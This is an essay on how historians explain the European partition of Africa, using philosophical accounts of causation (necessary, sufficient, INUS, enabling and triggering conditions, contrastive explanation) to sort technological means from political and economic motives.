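# Necessary, sufficient and enabling causes in historical explanations of conquest

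## The conquest of Africa and the dispute over means and motives

In the partition of Africa, or Scramble for Africa, European powers divided nearly the whole continent among themselves between about 1880 and 1914. Britain, France, Germany, Portugal, Italy, Spain and King Leopold II of Belgium took part. Historians agree on the outline of what happened but have argued for more than a century about why. Some of the argument is about facts, such as what a government expected to earn from a colony, but much of it is about what "cause" means. A historian who writes that steamers, quinine and machine guns caused the conquest may mean that it could not have happened without them, that they set it off, or only that they made it cheap. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

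### What happened between 1880 and 1914

Europeans had traded on the African coasts since the fifteenth century, mostly from forts and trading posts, but they still held few large territories in 1880. France had begun to conquer Algeria in 1830, and Britain had taken the Cape Colony from the Dutch during the Napoleonic Wars. Macmillan's *The Scramble for Africa, 1880–1914*, part of a university textbook, puts European control at barely 20 percent of the continent in 1880 and over 90 percent by 1914, when only Ethiopia and Liberia remained independent. Macmillan's *The European Presence in Africa Before 1880* gives 10 percent for the years before 1880. The estimates probably differ because control came in degrees, from a treaty with a coastal ruler to a garrison and a tax office, and the total depends on which of these is counted. By either estimate, Europeans took at least 70 percent of Africa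 in about thirty-five years.

*The Partitioning of Africa*, by the economic historian Jutta Bolt, gives the main steps. In 1882 Britain occupied Egypt to protect the Suez Canal, its short route to India. Leopold had hired the explorer Henry Morton Stanley to obtain concessions from rulers along the Congo, and Pierre de Brazza was signing treaties in the same region for France. The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, claimed Togo, Cameroon and what is now Namibia, and called a conference in Berlin in late 1884. There the powers agreed that a state could keep others out of a territory once it had effective control of it. They then extended their rule through treaties, private companies with the right to govern, and armies, much faster in some places than in others. Britain could not declare victory over the Igbo of southern Nigeria until 1910, and Ethiopia beat an invading Italian army at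 Adwa in 1896 and kept its independence.

Writers often place the conquest of Africa within the worldwide growth of European control. The historian Daniel Headrick (2010), in *Imperialism and Technology*, the introduction to *Power over Peoples*, cites D. K. Fieldhouse's estimate that Europeans controlled 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and 84.4 percent in 1914. Africa has only about a fifth of the world's land, so its partition can account for roughly a third of that rise at most. The rest happened in Asia, Australia and the Americas, often earlier and by other means.

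### The means

Three technologies recur in accounts of how Europeans conquered Africa. Steamers could travel up rivers against the current, and armed ones could enter shallow waters closed to sailing ships. At sea, steam cut the cost and time of the voyage between Europe and Africa. Quinine, a drug from the bark of the South American cinchona tree, reduced deaths from malaria among Europeans, who used it from the 1840s onward. Before that, on Bolt's figures, between 250 and 500 of every 1,000 Europeans who travelled to tropical Africa died, mostly of malaria. The third technology was new guns, chiefly breech-loading rifles and machine guns. A breech-loading rifle takes its cartridge at the rear of the barrel, so a soldier can fire it much faster than a musket loaded from the muzzle. The Maxim gun, which was light enough for troops to carry, became the machine gun Europeans usually used in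 Africa.

The list of means varies from author to author. Headrick adds the telegraph. Bolt adds the administrative capacity of nineteenth-century European states and the racial beliefs with which Europeans justified their rule, though these beliefs look more like a motive, or a justification for one, than a means. "Capability" is a convenient word for all these means, but it has to cover organisation as well as hardware. It is also relative. Many African states had large numbers of firearms, but most were old, so the gap between the two sides' arsenals was what counted in a war.

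### The motives

Capability alone does not tell anyone why a government would want the Congo. Historians have proposed at least these reasons:

- Trade: manufacturers wanted new markets and raw materials, especially during the long depression of 1873 to 1896.
- Investment: owners of capital wanted profitable places to put it, an explanation that most readers associate with J. A. Hobson and V. I. Lenin.
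- Strategy: Britain wanted to protect its sea routes to India.
- Rivalry: each power wanted to keep the others from gaining ground in Africa, or from shutting its traders out.
- Prestige: governments wanted the standing of a great power, and officers and explorers on the spot wanted careers and fame.
- Local crises: upheavals inside African states threatened European trade or influence and drew governments in.
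- Religion and reform: missionaries and opponents of slavery wanted European protection for their work.

Koponen (1993), in *The Partition of Africa*, surveys the dispute over what caused the partition. Some historians attribute it to the needs of European capitalism, others to diplomacy and grand strategy. A third group looks for the causes in Africa itself, treating the European urge to expand as a constant and asking why Europeans expanded where and when they did. Koponen finds that most historians who work from archives accept several motives and weigh them differently for different territories.

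Koponen makes two points about what a motive can explain. First, officials knew very little about the African interior and acted on guesses about what might be there, so a colony's failure to make a profit does not prove that its founders had no economic motive. Second, a motive is not the same as a cause, since a minister may want a territory for twenty years and never get it. Koponen still holds that nobody can explain the partition without examining the reasons of the men who made the decisions. This seems right, because armies went into Africa only after someone decided to send them.

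### Headrick's complaint

Headrick objects that this literature has mostly been a debate about motives. He first made this objection in a 1979 article in the *Journal of Modern History*. According to *Imperialism and War Technology*, an abstract of that article, he described a political school and an economic school, both concerned with motives, while some historians denied that technological change had made any difference. Headrick (1981) developed the subject into a book, *The Tools of Empire*, whose introduction has sections on the place of technology in the literature and on "the causes of this disregard". In 2010 he wrote that most historians took for granted that the Western powers had the technical and financial means to do what they wanted. According to him, a few mentioned "prerequisites" or "a power advantage" without examining them further, and others thought the matter too trivial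 to mention.

An early counterexample to Headrick's criticism is J. Holland Rose's *The Development of the European Nations, 1870-1914* (1916), first published in 1905. Rose named three conditions as "essential" to any great effort of colonisation: people must know that the new lands are worth having, the older nations must have the vitality to send settlers and money, and mechanical appliances must be available to overcome natural obstacles. He went on to list the improving steamship and locomotive, electricity, tropical medicine and the repeating rifle. Rose thus put technology among the conditions of conquest three-quarters of a century before *The Tools of Empire*. But he gives these conditions about three pages and then turns to the diplomats, which is more or less the habit that Headrick describes.

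Historians' neglect of means also continued after Headrick complained about it. Koponen's nineteen-page survey, published twelve years after Headrick's book, covers weapons in part of one sentence, with Headrick in a footnote, and does not mention quinine. By contrast, Bolt's more recent chapter, written for students, begins with the factors that "enabled" the conquest before discussing why Europeans wanted it.

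Headrick concludes that technology is "a necessary, if not sufficient, explanation for the New Imperialism in Africa and Asia", the burst of empire-building that began in the middle of the nineteenth century. He presents this as a view that historians now widely share. In the same introduction, he denies that better weapons explain the British conquest of India, which he credits to tactics and organisation, and he warns against making a law of history out of one period. A review of the 2010 book in Connections likewise interprets his position as being that technology helped Western empires to spread but did not guarantee their success.

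The formula is still ambiguous. A few pages later Headrick writes that the revolution in firearms made the century's expansion "not only possible but cheap, easy, and rapid". Saying that firearms made expansion possible implies that they were necessary, whereas saying that they made it cheap is a weaker claim, because Europeans might have expanded even at a higher cost.

### Words for kinds of cause

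An everyday example helps to separate the terms. A burglar climbs through an upstairs window using a ladder the owners left in the garden. Did the ladder cause the burglary?

A necessary cause is a factor without which the outcome would not have happened in the circumstances. A burglar's ladder was necessary if every other way in was locked and he had no tools, but not if the back door stood open, even though he used the ladder. The words "in the circumstances" matter because burglars don't generally need ladders.

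A sufficient cause is a factor, or a set of factors, that brings about the outcome given the background. The ladder alone was not sufficient, because ladders lie in gardens for years without anyone climbing them. A ladder together with a man who wants the silver, an empty house and no alarm may well be sufficient. Most of what historians call causes are members of sets like this one. Philosophers call such a member an INUS condition if the set would not be sufficient without it.

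The other two terms describe the role a factor plays. An enabling condition is a standing factor that makes the outcome possible without starting the process that leads to it, such as the ladder that had been in the garden since spring. A triggering cause is a change that starts the process, given the enabling conditions. In the burglary, the trigger was the family's departure on holiday on Friday, which the burglar saw. This distinction is independent of the earlier one, so either kind of factor may or may not be necessary. The ladder was unnecessary if the burglar could have used an open door, and a trigger is unnecessary if other events that could have started the process were bound to happen.

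To test whether a factor was necessary, historians ask what would have happened had it been absent and as much else as possible unchanged. If a burglar used a ladder to steal silver while the owners were on holiday, the question is whether he would have gone home without the ladder or forced the kitchen window. The answer depends on how easily he could force the window and how badly he wanted the silver, so studying the ladder is not enough. For the same reason, a history of the Maxim gun, however good, cannot show by itself that Europeans needed the gun to conquer Africa.

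### Four readings of one sentence

The claim that technology caused the conquest can mean that technology was necessary: without steamers, quinine and modern guns, Europeans would not have partitioned Africa by 1914. Testing this claim requires evidence about possible substitutes and about what Europeans achieved before they had these things. The Cape and Algeria are weak counterexamples. European conquest there began before quinine was in general use and long before the Maxim gun, but, as Bolt notes, the disease environment in the far north and south was less hostile to Europeans. A conquest in the malarial interior without quinine would be a much stronger counterexample.

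A writer might make the bolder claim that technology was sufficient, meaning that the new means were enough to bring about the partition given the ambitions European states already had. We can test this claim by looking for times or places where the means were present but conquest did not follow. One is the middle of the nineteenth century, when, Rose observes, the steamship and the locomotive were available but, outside the English-speaking peoples, there was no general wish to expand. If he is right, we cannot simply assume the ambitions as background. Ethiopia's victory in 1896 is weak evidence against sufficiency, because Ethiopia had a large arsenal of its own and so the case is a poor test of what happens when only one side has modern weapons.

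The sentence may also mean that new technology triggered the scramble, which would explain why it began around 1880 and not in 1850 or 1910. Koponen gives two most likely starting dates, 1876, when Leopold convened his geographical conference, and 1879, when the French began their drive inland from Senegal. He considers the scramble fully under way by 1882. Quinine had been in use for more than thirty years by then, and Hiram Maxim did not build his gun until 1884. Breech-loading rifles, which the main European armies adopted in the 1860s and 1870s, fit the dates better. Quinine is therefore unlikely to have been the trigger, and the Maxim gun cannot have been. Quinine could still have been an enabling condition, since such a condition can be in place for decades before the event it makes possible.

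The claim may instead be that better means made conquest cheaper and less deadly for Europeans, and that governments then acted on motives they would otherwise have left alone. Technology could then have mattered a great deal without being necessary, because Europeans might still have taken a third of the continent, or all of it by 1940, if conquest had remained more expensive and deadly. The evidence for this reading would come from campaign budgets, death rates and the papers of ministers who refused to act. Bolt describes how the British government at first declined to annex the kingdom of Buganda, in present-day Uganda, because it thought the cost too high, and gave way when missionaries won over public opinion. Here the motive grew while the cost stayed the same, but the episode does suggest that ministers were weighing one against the other. There are readings beyond these four. Headrick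 himself holds that a technological advantage is "itself a motive for imperialism", and if that is so, historians cannot treat means and motives as wholly separate.

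## Fixing what is to be explained: the whole partition or each annexation

Each of these four readings is about the cause of "the conquest", a phrase that historians use for several different outcomes. One historian wants to know why Europeans invaded at all, another why they won, and another why Britain rather than France took Egypt. A cause of one outcome need not be a cause of the others. So before comparing the importance of steamers and ambitions, a historian has to state the outcome and what she is contrasting it with.

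### Why this rather than that

The contrast matters because most why-questions are ambiguous without one. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen used the example of why Adam ate the apple. Adam's hunger explains why he ate it rather than throwing it away, but not why he ate an apple rather than a pear. Alan Garfinkel used the bank robber Willie Sutton, who is asked by a priest why he robs banks and replies that banks are where the money is. That explains why he robs banks rather than grocers' shops, but the priest wanted to know why he robs anyone. Historians of empire canisagree in the same way because they are answering different questions. The Suez Canal explains why Britain took Egypt rather than some other place, but it explains very little about why Britain was taking territory at all.

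Philosophers call this contrastive explanation, and the alternative that did not happen the foil. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, gives the example of a famine in India. A drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than last year. If other countries had the same drought but no famine, the drought cannot explain why the famine struck India rather than them, but India's failure to store grain may. Lipton's rule is to look for a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the foil.

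Lipton's rule is stricter than David Lewis's earlier proposal, which requires only citing a cause of what happened that would not have caused the alternative. British steamers helped Britain to take Egypt, and they would not have helped France to take it, because the French would have used their own. By Lewis's rule, then, British steamers explain why Britain rather than France took Egypt, which can't be right when both navies had steamers. Lipton makes the same objection with an example about invitations from two universities. His own rule excludes the steamers because they have a French counterpart.

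Lipton admits that real cases nearly always differ from their foils in several ways, and he leaves open what to do then. Africa in 1880 differed from Africa in 1830 in dozens of ways. Naming the foil shortens the list of possible causes, but historians still have to choose among those that remain.

### Five outcomes

At least five questions hide in "why did Europeans conquer Africa?", and the likelier difference-maker is not the same for all of them.

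| Question | Foil | Likelier difference-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Why did Europeans attempt conquest? | They go on trading from the coast | Motive |
| Why did they succeed? | They invade and lose | Capability |
| Why after 1880? | They do it in 1830 | Capability, with new motives close behind |
| Why nearly everywhere? | They take a few colonies | Capability together with rivalry |
| Why did this power take this territory? | Another power takes it | Motive and local events |

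A government with steamers and rifles can still decide to stay on the coast. When the question is why it attempted conquest instead, its means are the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in its reasons. One of those reasons is how much money and how many lives it expects conquest to take, and its capability can still affect the decision by changing that expectation.

Once an army is in the field, the foil is defeat. Losing invaders usually want to win as much as winning ones do, which suggests that the difference lies in capability, political as well as military. Bolt describes how the British in West Africa fought the Yoruba in 1892–93, Benin in 1897 and then the emirates of the Sokoto Caliphate, each of which had to fight alone, until the whole caliphate fell in 1903. Peoples without a central state often held out longer because no ruler could surrender for them, and the French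 needed twenty years to subdue the forest communities of Ivory Coast. Motive still plays some part in success. After the Zulu beat a British army at Isandlwana in 1879, Britain sent reinforcements and destroyed their kingdom within months. Italy made peace after Ethiopia defeated it at Adwa. Ethiopia was a stronger opponent than the Zulu, but the British and Italian governments also differed in how much they would commit to reversing a defeat.

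The explanation for the partition's timing depends on the foil. Merchants wanted trade and missionaries wanted converts in 1830 as well as in 1880, so by Lipton's rule those desires cannot explain why the partition came at the later date. Regular use of quinine and breech-loading rifles can, since Europeans did not regularly use either in 1830. The long depression and a newly united Germany also separate the two dates, so capability is only the likelier answer. If the foil is 1870, changes in the motives and politics of the 1870s deserve more attention, because Europeans already had quinine and steamers by then and their armies were taking up breech-loaders.

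The extent of the partition is the hardest part to explain. Reasons for wanting particular territories varied a great deal, so whatever explains why Europeans took nearly all of Africa should hold across most of the continent. Europe's military advantage did, more or less, and so did rivalry between the European powers, particularly after the Berlin Conference gave each a reason to establish control before the others could. Military advantage is a slightly better explanation because the Portuguese, Dutch, British and French had competed for African forts and trading posts for centuries without dividing the interior. But it doesn't explain why any power wanted territory such as the Sahara.

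Britain, France and Germany all had modern weapons and medicine, so capability seldom explains why one of them rather than another took a territory. It may explain why a weaker power got less than it wanted. Portugal, for example, relied on African armies for much of its fighting, and according to Bolt it could not claim control of Angola until well into the twentieth century.

### General conditions and particular causes

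The questions about extent and about particular territories differ in another way, which Garfinkel illustrated with an example about exam grades. *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (Haslanger 2015) uses the example to explain how social structures can be causes. A teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A because she wrote the best paper in the class. The teacher's decision, not her paper, explains why there is exactly one A. If Mary had stayed at home, somebody else would have got it.

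Around 1990, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit developed a related idea called "program explanation". A program explanation cites a general condition that ensures some outcome of a certain kind, while particular causes determine which one occurs. In one of their examples, a closed flask of water cracks when the water boils. A particular molecule broke the glass, but if it had been elsewhere, another would have done the same, because water at that temperature contains plenty of molecules with enough energy. The temperature therefore ensured that some molecule would break the glass. The name comes from computers, where a program ensures a result and the electronics produce it.

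Applied to Africa, the claim would be that Europe's military and medical advantage ensured that most territories would fall to one European power or another. A canal, a treaty or an ambitious officer would then have determined which territories fell, when and to whom. A simplified calculation shows when such a claim could hold.

If Africa consists of 30 territories and each has a 0.8 chance of annexation by 1914, independently of the others, the expected number of annexations is 24. Under the binomial distribution, the chance that at least 20 territories are annexed is about 97 percent. The chance that all 30 are annexed is 0.8 to the power 30, or about 0.1 percent.

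So someone who knew only the figure of 0.8 could predict with confidence that most of the continent would fall, but not that any particular territory would, or that all of them would. A condition strong enough to explain the conquest of most of Africa may be far too weak to explain the conquest of all of it.

### When one claim provokes the next

The calculation assumed that the annexations were independent, which they plainly weren't. Governments claimed territory partly because other governments were claiming it.

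A bag of four black balls and one white ball gives a simple model of this. Each draw represents one territory, and a black ball means that some power annexes it. After each draw, the ball goes back into the bag with another of the same colour. Each annexation therefore raises the chance that the next territory is annexed, and each failure lowers it. The chance is 5 in 6 after one annexation and 4 in 6 after one failure. Before the first draw, every territory still has a 0.8 chance of annexation, as in the earlier case, so the only change is that the outcomes now depend on one another.

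| Outcome | Independent annexations | Each annexation encourages the next |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20 of 30 fall | 97% | 81% |
| At least 28 of 30 fall | 4% | 32% |
| All 30 fall | 0.1% | 12% |

The chance that fewer than 20 territories fall has risen from about 3 percent to 19 percent. Independent successes and failures tend to cancel out over 30 territories. In the bag they tend to reinforce each other, so the first few outcomes affect the total, and a few early failures can hold it down. This weakens the program explanation, because the general condition no longer ensures that most territories fall.

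The bag also makes near-total partition much likelier. Only Ethiopia and Liberia escaped annexation, which corresponds very roughly to 28 out of 30, and that result is about seven times as likely with the bag as with independence. This does not prove that annexations provoked one another, because independent annexations with a chance of 0.93 each would make 28 or more likelier still, at about 65 percent. To distinguish between these explanations, historians need evidence of how governments reacted to each other's claims.

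Dependence can also make the total more predictable. If a government has a limited number of soldiers, sending them to one territory makes the government less likely to take another. Garfinkel's class is the extreme case, since the number of As is certain although nobody knows who will get the A.

### Egypt in 1882

The British occupation of Egypt shows how a cause can fully explain one case but only partly explain the partition of the continent. The Suez Canal opened in 1869 and shortened the voyage from Europe to the East African coast by about 7,000 kilometres. French and British influence in Egypt grew quickly afterwards, and the two governments began to control its finances. In 1882, on Bolt's account, the British felt they had to defend the canal against Egyptian nationalists and feared that France would take over the country if they did not. They invaded and took control, though Egypt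 remained an Ottoman province in name until 1914.

This explains well why Britain took Egypt, and why in 1882 rather than 1875, but it does not apply elsewhere. The Congo had no canal, and nobody invaded Ivory Coast to protect the route to India. Quinine may have mattered a great deal in the Congo, but it cannot have mattered much as far north as Egypt.

But a local cause can affect a whole continent without being present everywhere in it, if the event it produces provokes others. Bolt writes that the occupation of Egypt set off intense competition between Britain and France over the Nile valley, which brought them to the brink of war by 1884. Bismarck doubted that colonies were useful, but he began to fear that Britain and France would claim all of Africa, and he then claimed Togo, Cameroon and Namibia. If that is right, the Suez Canal contributed to the German annexation of Togo, even though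 Germany had no canal to defend there.

Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher emphasized this chain in *Africa and the Victorians* (1961), in which the Egyptian crisis sets off the scramble. The dates weaken the strongest version of their argument. The French push inland from Senegal began in 1879 and de Brazza founded Brazzaville in 1880, both before Britain occupied Egypt in 1882. The chain therefore had more than one beginning, and some of it would probably have happened even if Britain had stayed out of Egypt.

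### Is there anything left to explain?

A historian who works on single colonies may doubt that the partition as a whole needs a separate explanation. On this view, the partition is just the annexations taken together, so once we have explained Egypt, Togo, the Congo and all the rest, there is nothing left to explain.

The partition consisted of the annexations, so explaining every annexation leaves no event unexplained. A full set of local explanations shows why exactly these territories fell to exactly these powers. But the question of why nearly all of Africa fell, rather than a little of it, has a different foil, and to answer it we need to know what would have changed the total. In Garfinkel's example, a teacher had fixed the number of As in a class, and fifty accurate accounts of why each student wrote a better or worse paper would not reveal this. Local explanations may also include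 many details that made no difference to the total, such as which officer signed which treaty.

Historians have made a similar complaint about their own field. *Unscrambling the scramble* quotes several, including Andrew Porter, who remarked that further local studies often add comparatively little to general understanding. Barrie Ratcliffe warned that case studies might replace analysis of the partition as a whole, and thought it was not enough to say that many separate chains of events converged in the partition.

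Comparing the cases with one another may not help either. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations*, distinguished the causes of individual cases of a disease from the causes of its rate in a population. If everyone in a population is equally exposed to something necessary for the disease, comparing the sick with the healthy will not detect it, and will show only what makes some people more susceptible. European armies carried modern rifles into Ethiopia as well as into the territories they conquered. Comparing Ethiopia with its neighbours can therefore show what made Ethiopia harder to conquer, but it may miss what made most of the continent vulnerable. To find that, historians have to look at another period or another part of the world.

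The objection has some force, because not every aggregate has a general explanation. Haslanger compares a dog treat inside a ball with a handful of loose treats. The ball's path explains where the treat inside it ends up, because the two move together, but being one of a handful explains almost nothing about where a loose treat lands. The partition might have been like the handful, a possibility raised in the opening essay of a collection edited by Penrose (1975), *European Imperialism and the Partition of Africa*, which is titled "Coincidence or Conjuncture?" Coincidence seems unlikely. Europeans stayed mostly on the coast for four centuries and then took nearly all of the interior in thirty-five years, and unrelated local causes would not normally cluster like that. The clustering is evidence that something linked the cases, but it does not show whether the link was new rifles, the depression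 or a chain of provocations.

### Two errors

One error is to infer the cause of the whole partition from a single case, which social scientists sometimes call the atomistic fallacy. Britain's taking of Egypt for strategic reasons shows that strategic fear could lead a government to take an African territory, but not that strategy caused the partition as a whole. Humphreys and Suganami (2024) argue in *Causal Inquiry in International Relations* that a single persuasive case can support a causal claim of this modest sort, as one person whose mood improves through exercise can show that exercise can improve mood. Finding out how many other annexations had the same cause requires studying those annexations.

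Humphreys and Suganami also argue that exceptions do not refute causal claims, since a feather that drifts on the wind is no evidence against gravity. This matters when historians test a general theory on one region. Foeken (1995), in *On the causes of the partition of Central Africa, 1875-85*, examined thirteen theories of the partition or of late nineteenth-century imperialism and found all of them inadequate. That is a serious problem for the theories in Central Africa, but a theory that fails there could still be right about most of the continent. If it also failed in many other regions, it would explain little of the partition.

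The reverse error is to infer the cause of a particular case from the cause of the whole, a form of the ecological fallacy. Even if superior weapons explain why most of Africa fell, they may not explain why a given kingdom did. Bolt notes that Europeans obtained many regions through treaties, which the African signatories typically understood as pacts of friendship or protection against attack. In the early 1890s the ruling elite of Buganda gave the British military and political help against the rival kingdoms of Toro, Bunyoro and Ankole, and received a favoured position in the new protectorate in return. Explaining the fall of those three kingdoms by the Maxim gun alone would leave out Buganda's part in it.

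## Sorting the conditions: necessary, sufficient, enabling and triggering

A historian who has specified the outcome to explain, such as the annexation of one territory by 1914, still has a long list of things that helped bring it about. These may include rifles, quinine, a harbour and a minister's fear of the French. The philosopher J. L. Mackie worked out a way to state what each one contributes.

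### Mackie's short-circuit

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, discusses a house fire that experts blame on an electrical short-circuit. On his account, they mean that the short-circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were enough to cause the fire. They don't mean that it was necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight. Nor do they mean that it was sufficient, because it would not have started the fire without inflammable material nearby, or if a good sprinkler had been in the right place.

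Call the short-circuit A, the inflammable material B and the absence of a sprinkler C. ABC is then a minimal sufficient condition: the three together produce a fire, and none of them is superfluous. The overturned stove belongs to another such set, DEF, and some further accident to GHI. If the house never burns without one of these sets, then:

fire if and only if (A and B and C) or (D and E and F) or (G and H and I) or …

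Each bracket is sufficient, and the whole list is both necessary and sufficient. Each letter is an INUS condition, an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. The N originally stood for "necessary", but "non-redundant" is more accurate because, as Mackie explains, something else might have been able to take A's place beside B and C.

In Mackie's general definition, X stands for everything that has to accompany A, and Y for all the other sufficient sets. A is an INUS condition of a result P if, for some X and some Y, "AX or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. The word "some" makes the definition usable, because the fire experts can know that there is an X and a Y without being able to list everything in them. Mackie calls causal knowledge of this kind "gappy", and most causal knowledge in history is gappy too.

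A claim about a single event, such as "the short-circuit caused this fire", usually implies more: that the short-circuit is at least an INUS condition of such a fire, that it happened, that the other conditions in its set were present, and that no complete set without it was present. The last of these is false if a stove also fell against the curtains at that moment. The same difficulty arises in Africa wherever two motives would each have been enough.

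The phrase "at least" covers factors that are more than INUS conditions, such as one that is sufficient alone. A factor that appears in every set on the list, as A does in "ABC or ADE or AFG", is necessary for the result, but Mackie still calls it an INUS condition. His example is the yellow fever virus, which is necessary for the disease but not sufficient, because some people are immune. So a historian who shows that steamers were an INUS condition of a conquest has not shown whether they were necessary.

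### Annexation in Mackie's form

A first attempt at a formula for Africa needs capability, access and a motive. Access means that the power has somewhere to start from, such as a coastal post, and that no stronger rival bars the way. Three of the motives that historians have proposed will do here:

annexation if and only if capability and access and (trade or strategy or rivalry)

Multiplied out, this has the same shape as the formula for the fire:

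(capability and access and trade) or (capability and access and strategy) or (capability and access and rivalry)

| Factor | Where it appears | Status if the formula is right |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | In every set | Necessary, and also an INUS condition |
| Access | In every set | Necessary, and also an INUS condition |
| Strategy | In one set | INUS condition only |
| Some motive or other | In every set | Necessary |

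The table helps explain why the debate about motives has lasted so long. Each motive is replaceable, so a historian can always find an annexation that lacked the motive her opponent favours. This shows that the motive was not necessary for annexation in general, but her opponent may never have claimed that it was. Such cases, however many, cannot refute the separate claim that annexation required some motive or other.

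Capability is necessary in this formula, but it is a bundle of things that may not each be necessary. In Mackie's example, people can discover that drinking wine causes intoxication long before they find out that the alcohol does it, and the first discovery is correct, though incomplete. Similarly, a historian may have good evidence that something in the bundle of steamers, quinine, rifles and organisation was necessary without knowing which. If breech-loading rifles and Maxim guns could each have won the same battles, then capability splits into alternatives just as motive does, and the Maxim gun is only an INUS condition. *Capability was necessary* therefore does not entail *the Maxim gun was necessary*, though popular accounts readily conflate the two.

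### What would count against it

The formula makes two claims, and a different kind of case threatens each.

If annexation happened where capability was missing, capability was not necessary. Headrick credits the British victories in India to tactics and organisation, and the British there seem to have had no technological lead. His account is evidence against the claim that European conquest in general required better weapons. It is not evidence against the formula, because capability includes organisation as well as weapons.

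That reply could make the historian's formula empty, because if she can always find some advantage that the winners must have had, no case can count against it. Mackie considered a similar worry about the claim that a particular virus is necessary for yellow fever. He answered that the claim is not a tautology, because doctors can identify the virus and the disease independently. Humphreys and Suganami disagree, arguing that yellow fever is simply the name for the disease which that virus causes. Whoever is right about the fever, Mackie's requirement of independent identification is useful here. Historians have to measure capability by something other than victory, such as the number of rifles on each side or the death rate of the garrison, preferably as it stood before the war.

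Treaties in which a ruler signed away territory without a fight are a harder case. Capability may have worked as a threat, or it may have mattered only when Europeans came to enforce the treaty. If it played neither role, the annexation is a counterexample to the claim that capability was necessary.

Cases where capability, access and a motive were all present but nobody annexed anything count against sufficiency. Buganda was one while the British government still thought it too costly to annex. One could add a fourth condition, that the motive must be strong enough to outweigh the cost. But strength and cost come in degrees, and the formula treats each condition as only present or absent. Mackie mentions that necessity and sufficiency are special cases of a more complicated relation, functional dependence, in which the result varies with the amounts of its causes, as annexation probably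 did.

Access may not belong in a minimal set of jointly sufficient conditions. If a strong enough power can always seize a harbour and push its rivals aside, capability and a motive are sufficient by themselves.

### The causal field

No list of conditions is literally sufficient. The short-circuit would not have burned the house down if a nuclear explosion had destroyed the earth a moment later, yet nobody includes the absence of that explosion among the causes. Mackie deals with this by using the idea of a causal field, which he took from the philosopher John Anderson. The field is the background that people take for granted when they ask a causal question. The full form of a causal claim is then "A caused P in relation to the field F", and A need only be part of a set of conditions that is sufficient within F.

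The field also limits what can count as a cause. "What causes influenza?" may mean "why do some human beings get it and others not?", in which case the virus is part of the answer. It may also mean "among people exposed to the virus, why do only some fall ill?", in which case the virus belongs to the field and cannot be the answer. Mackie allows that it is largely arbitrary whether one puts a feature in the field or among the possible causes, but one cannot do both at once.

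This gives the contrasts of time and place a simple form. If the question is why Britain rather than France took a territory, capability and access are roughly constant across the field, so they drop out, and the formula

capability and access and some motive

shrinks to

some motive.

If the question is why the partition came after 1880 rather than in the 1830s, the field takes in both periods. To the extent that the motives were the same in both, the formula shrinks to

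capability and access.

Capability is therefore a background condition in answering one question and the change that matters in answering the other, even though both answers use the same formula and facts. The second reduction is less exact than the first because some of the motives were new.

A historian can therefore take European superiority for granted in a chapter on Anglo-French rivalry and make it her main explanation in a chapter on why the partition happened when it did. She goes wrong if she takes it for granted while comparing Britain with France and then concludes that it did not matter to the partition. Much of the neglect that Headrick complained of may have begun this way, because diplomatic historians mostly asked which power got what, a question for which they could usually take European superiority for granted.

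### Choosing a cause from the conditions

Mackie thinks it "quite arbitrary" to call one member of a sufficient set the main cause and another secondary, since all of them were needed for the result. The logic is hard to fault, but people routinely single out causes, and they agree too often for the choice to be entirely arbitrary.

The best-known account of how people choose a cause from among the conditions comes from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1959). According to Dray (1986), in *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts*, they found two principles. People tend to choose whatever was abnormal. If a hurricane damages houses in a region that has never had one, people name the hurricane as the cause, but if hurricanes come every year, they name the residents' failure to strengthen their houses. People also tend to choose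 voluntary human actions. If a neighbour secretly weakens a roof before a storm, they name his action as the cause of its collapse, however rare the storm.

What counts as abnormal depends on a standard, and that standard often depends on values. Dray illustrates this with a dispute over the cause of the Second World War. A. J. P. Taylor thought Hitler's policies were aggressive but normal for a potential great power, so he attributed the war to the other powers' failure either to keep Germany weak or to let it regain its natural place. Hugh Trevor-Roper found Hitler far more aggressive than his immediate predecessors and blamed him. Historians can disagree about the partition of Africa in the same way. Someone who regards greed for territory as normal for states will look for what was new in the 1880s and identify the rifle as the cause, while someone who thinks governments ought not to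 take other people's land will blame the governments.

The preference for treating voluntary actions as causes has the same effect. Dray cites Norman Graebner's work on the Mexican War of 1846. Graebner argued that the United States could have increased its pressure, moderated its demands or let matters drift, whereas Mexico could only fight or capitulate, and that national honour ruled out capitulation. He therefore placed the cause entirely on the American side. By this reasoning, a minister who sends an expedition is a cause, while the quinine in its medical chest is only a condition. Historians who write about motives may be following ordinary habits of causal speech, which would obscure the importance of medicine even if it were very great.

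Hart and Honoré's test of abnormality is not altogether reliable. Lipton (1992) points out in *Causation Outside the Law* that normal things are often causes, as when sunlight warms a rock or pneumonia kills an old man. In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, a man with an ulcer gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife blames the parsnips and his doctor blames the ulcer, supposedly because each finds a different thing abnormal. Lipton objects that the parsnips would still explain the indigestion if the man ate them at every meal. Lipton thinks the test should be whether a factor made the result more likely. If a driver speeds for a while, slows down, and then hits a lorry at a junction, he would not have been there at that moment without the speeding. But nobody calls the speeding a cause, because it did not make a collision more likely. This is a useful check on historical anecdotes.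 A steamer that happened to deliver an officer to a village on the day of a quarrel may have been necessary for that quarrel without making a quarrel more likely.

R. G. Collingwood, a philosopher and historian of Roman Britain, distinguished several senses of "cause", in one of which the cause of a thing is the "handle" by which people can produce or prevent it. William Dray discusses this idea in the earlier chapter *Causal Laws and Causal Analysis*. After an explosion, a chemist, a night-watchman and a City Hall investigator may each name a different cause, because each could have taken different steps to prevent it. An African ruler in 1890 could not influence opinion in Paris but might be able to buy rifles, so for him the gap in weapons was the cause worth knowing about. A British voter who opposed annexation was in the reverse position, with a little influence on the government but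 none on the design of rifles.

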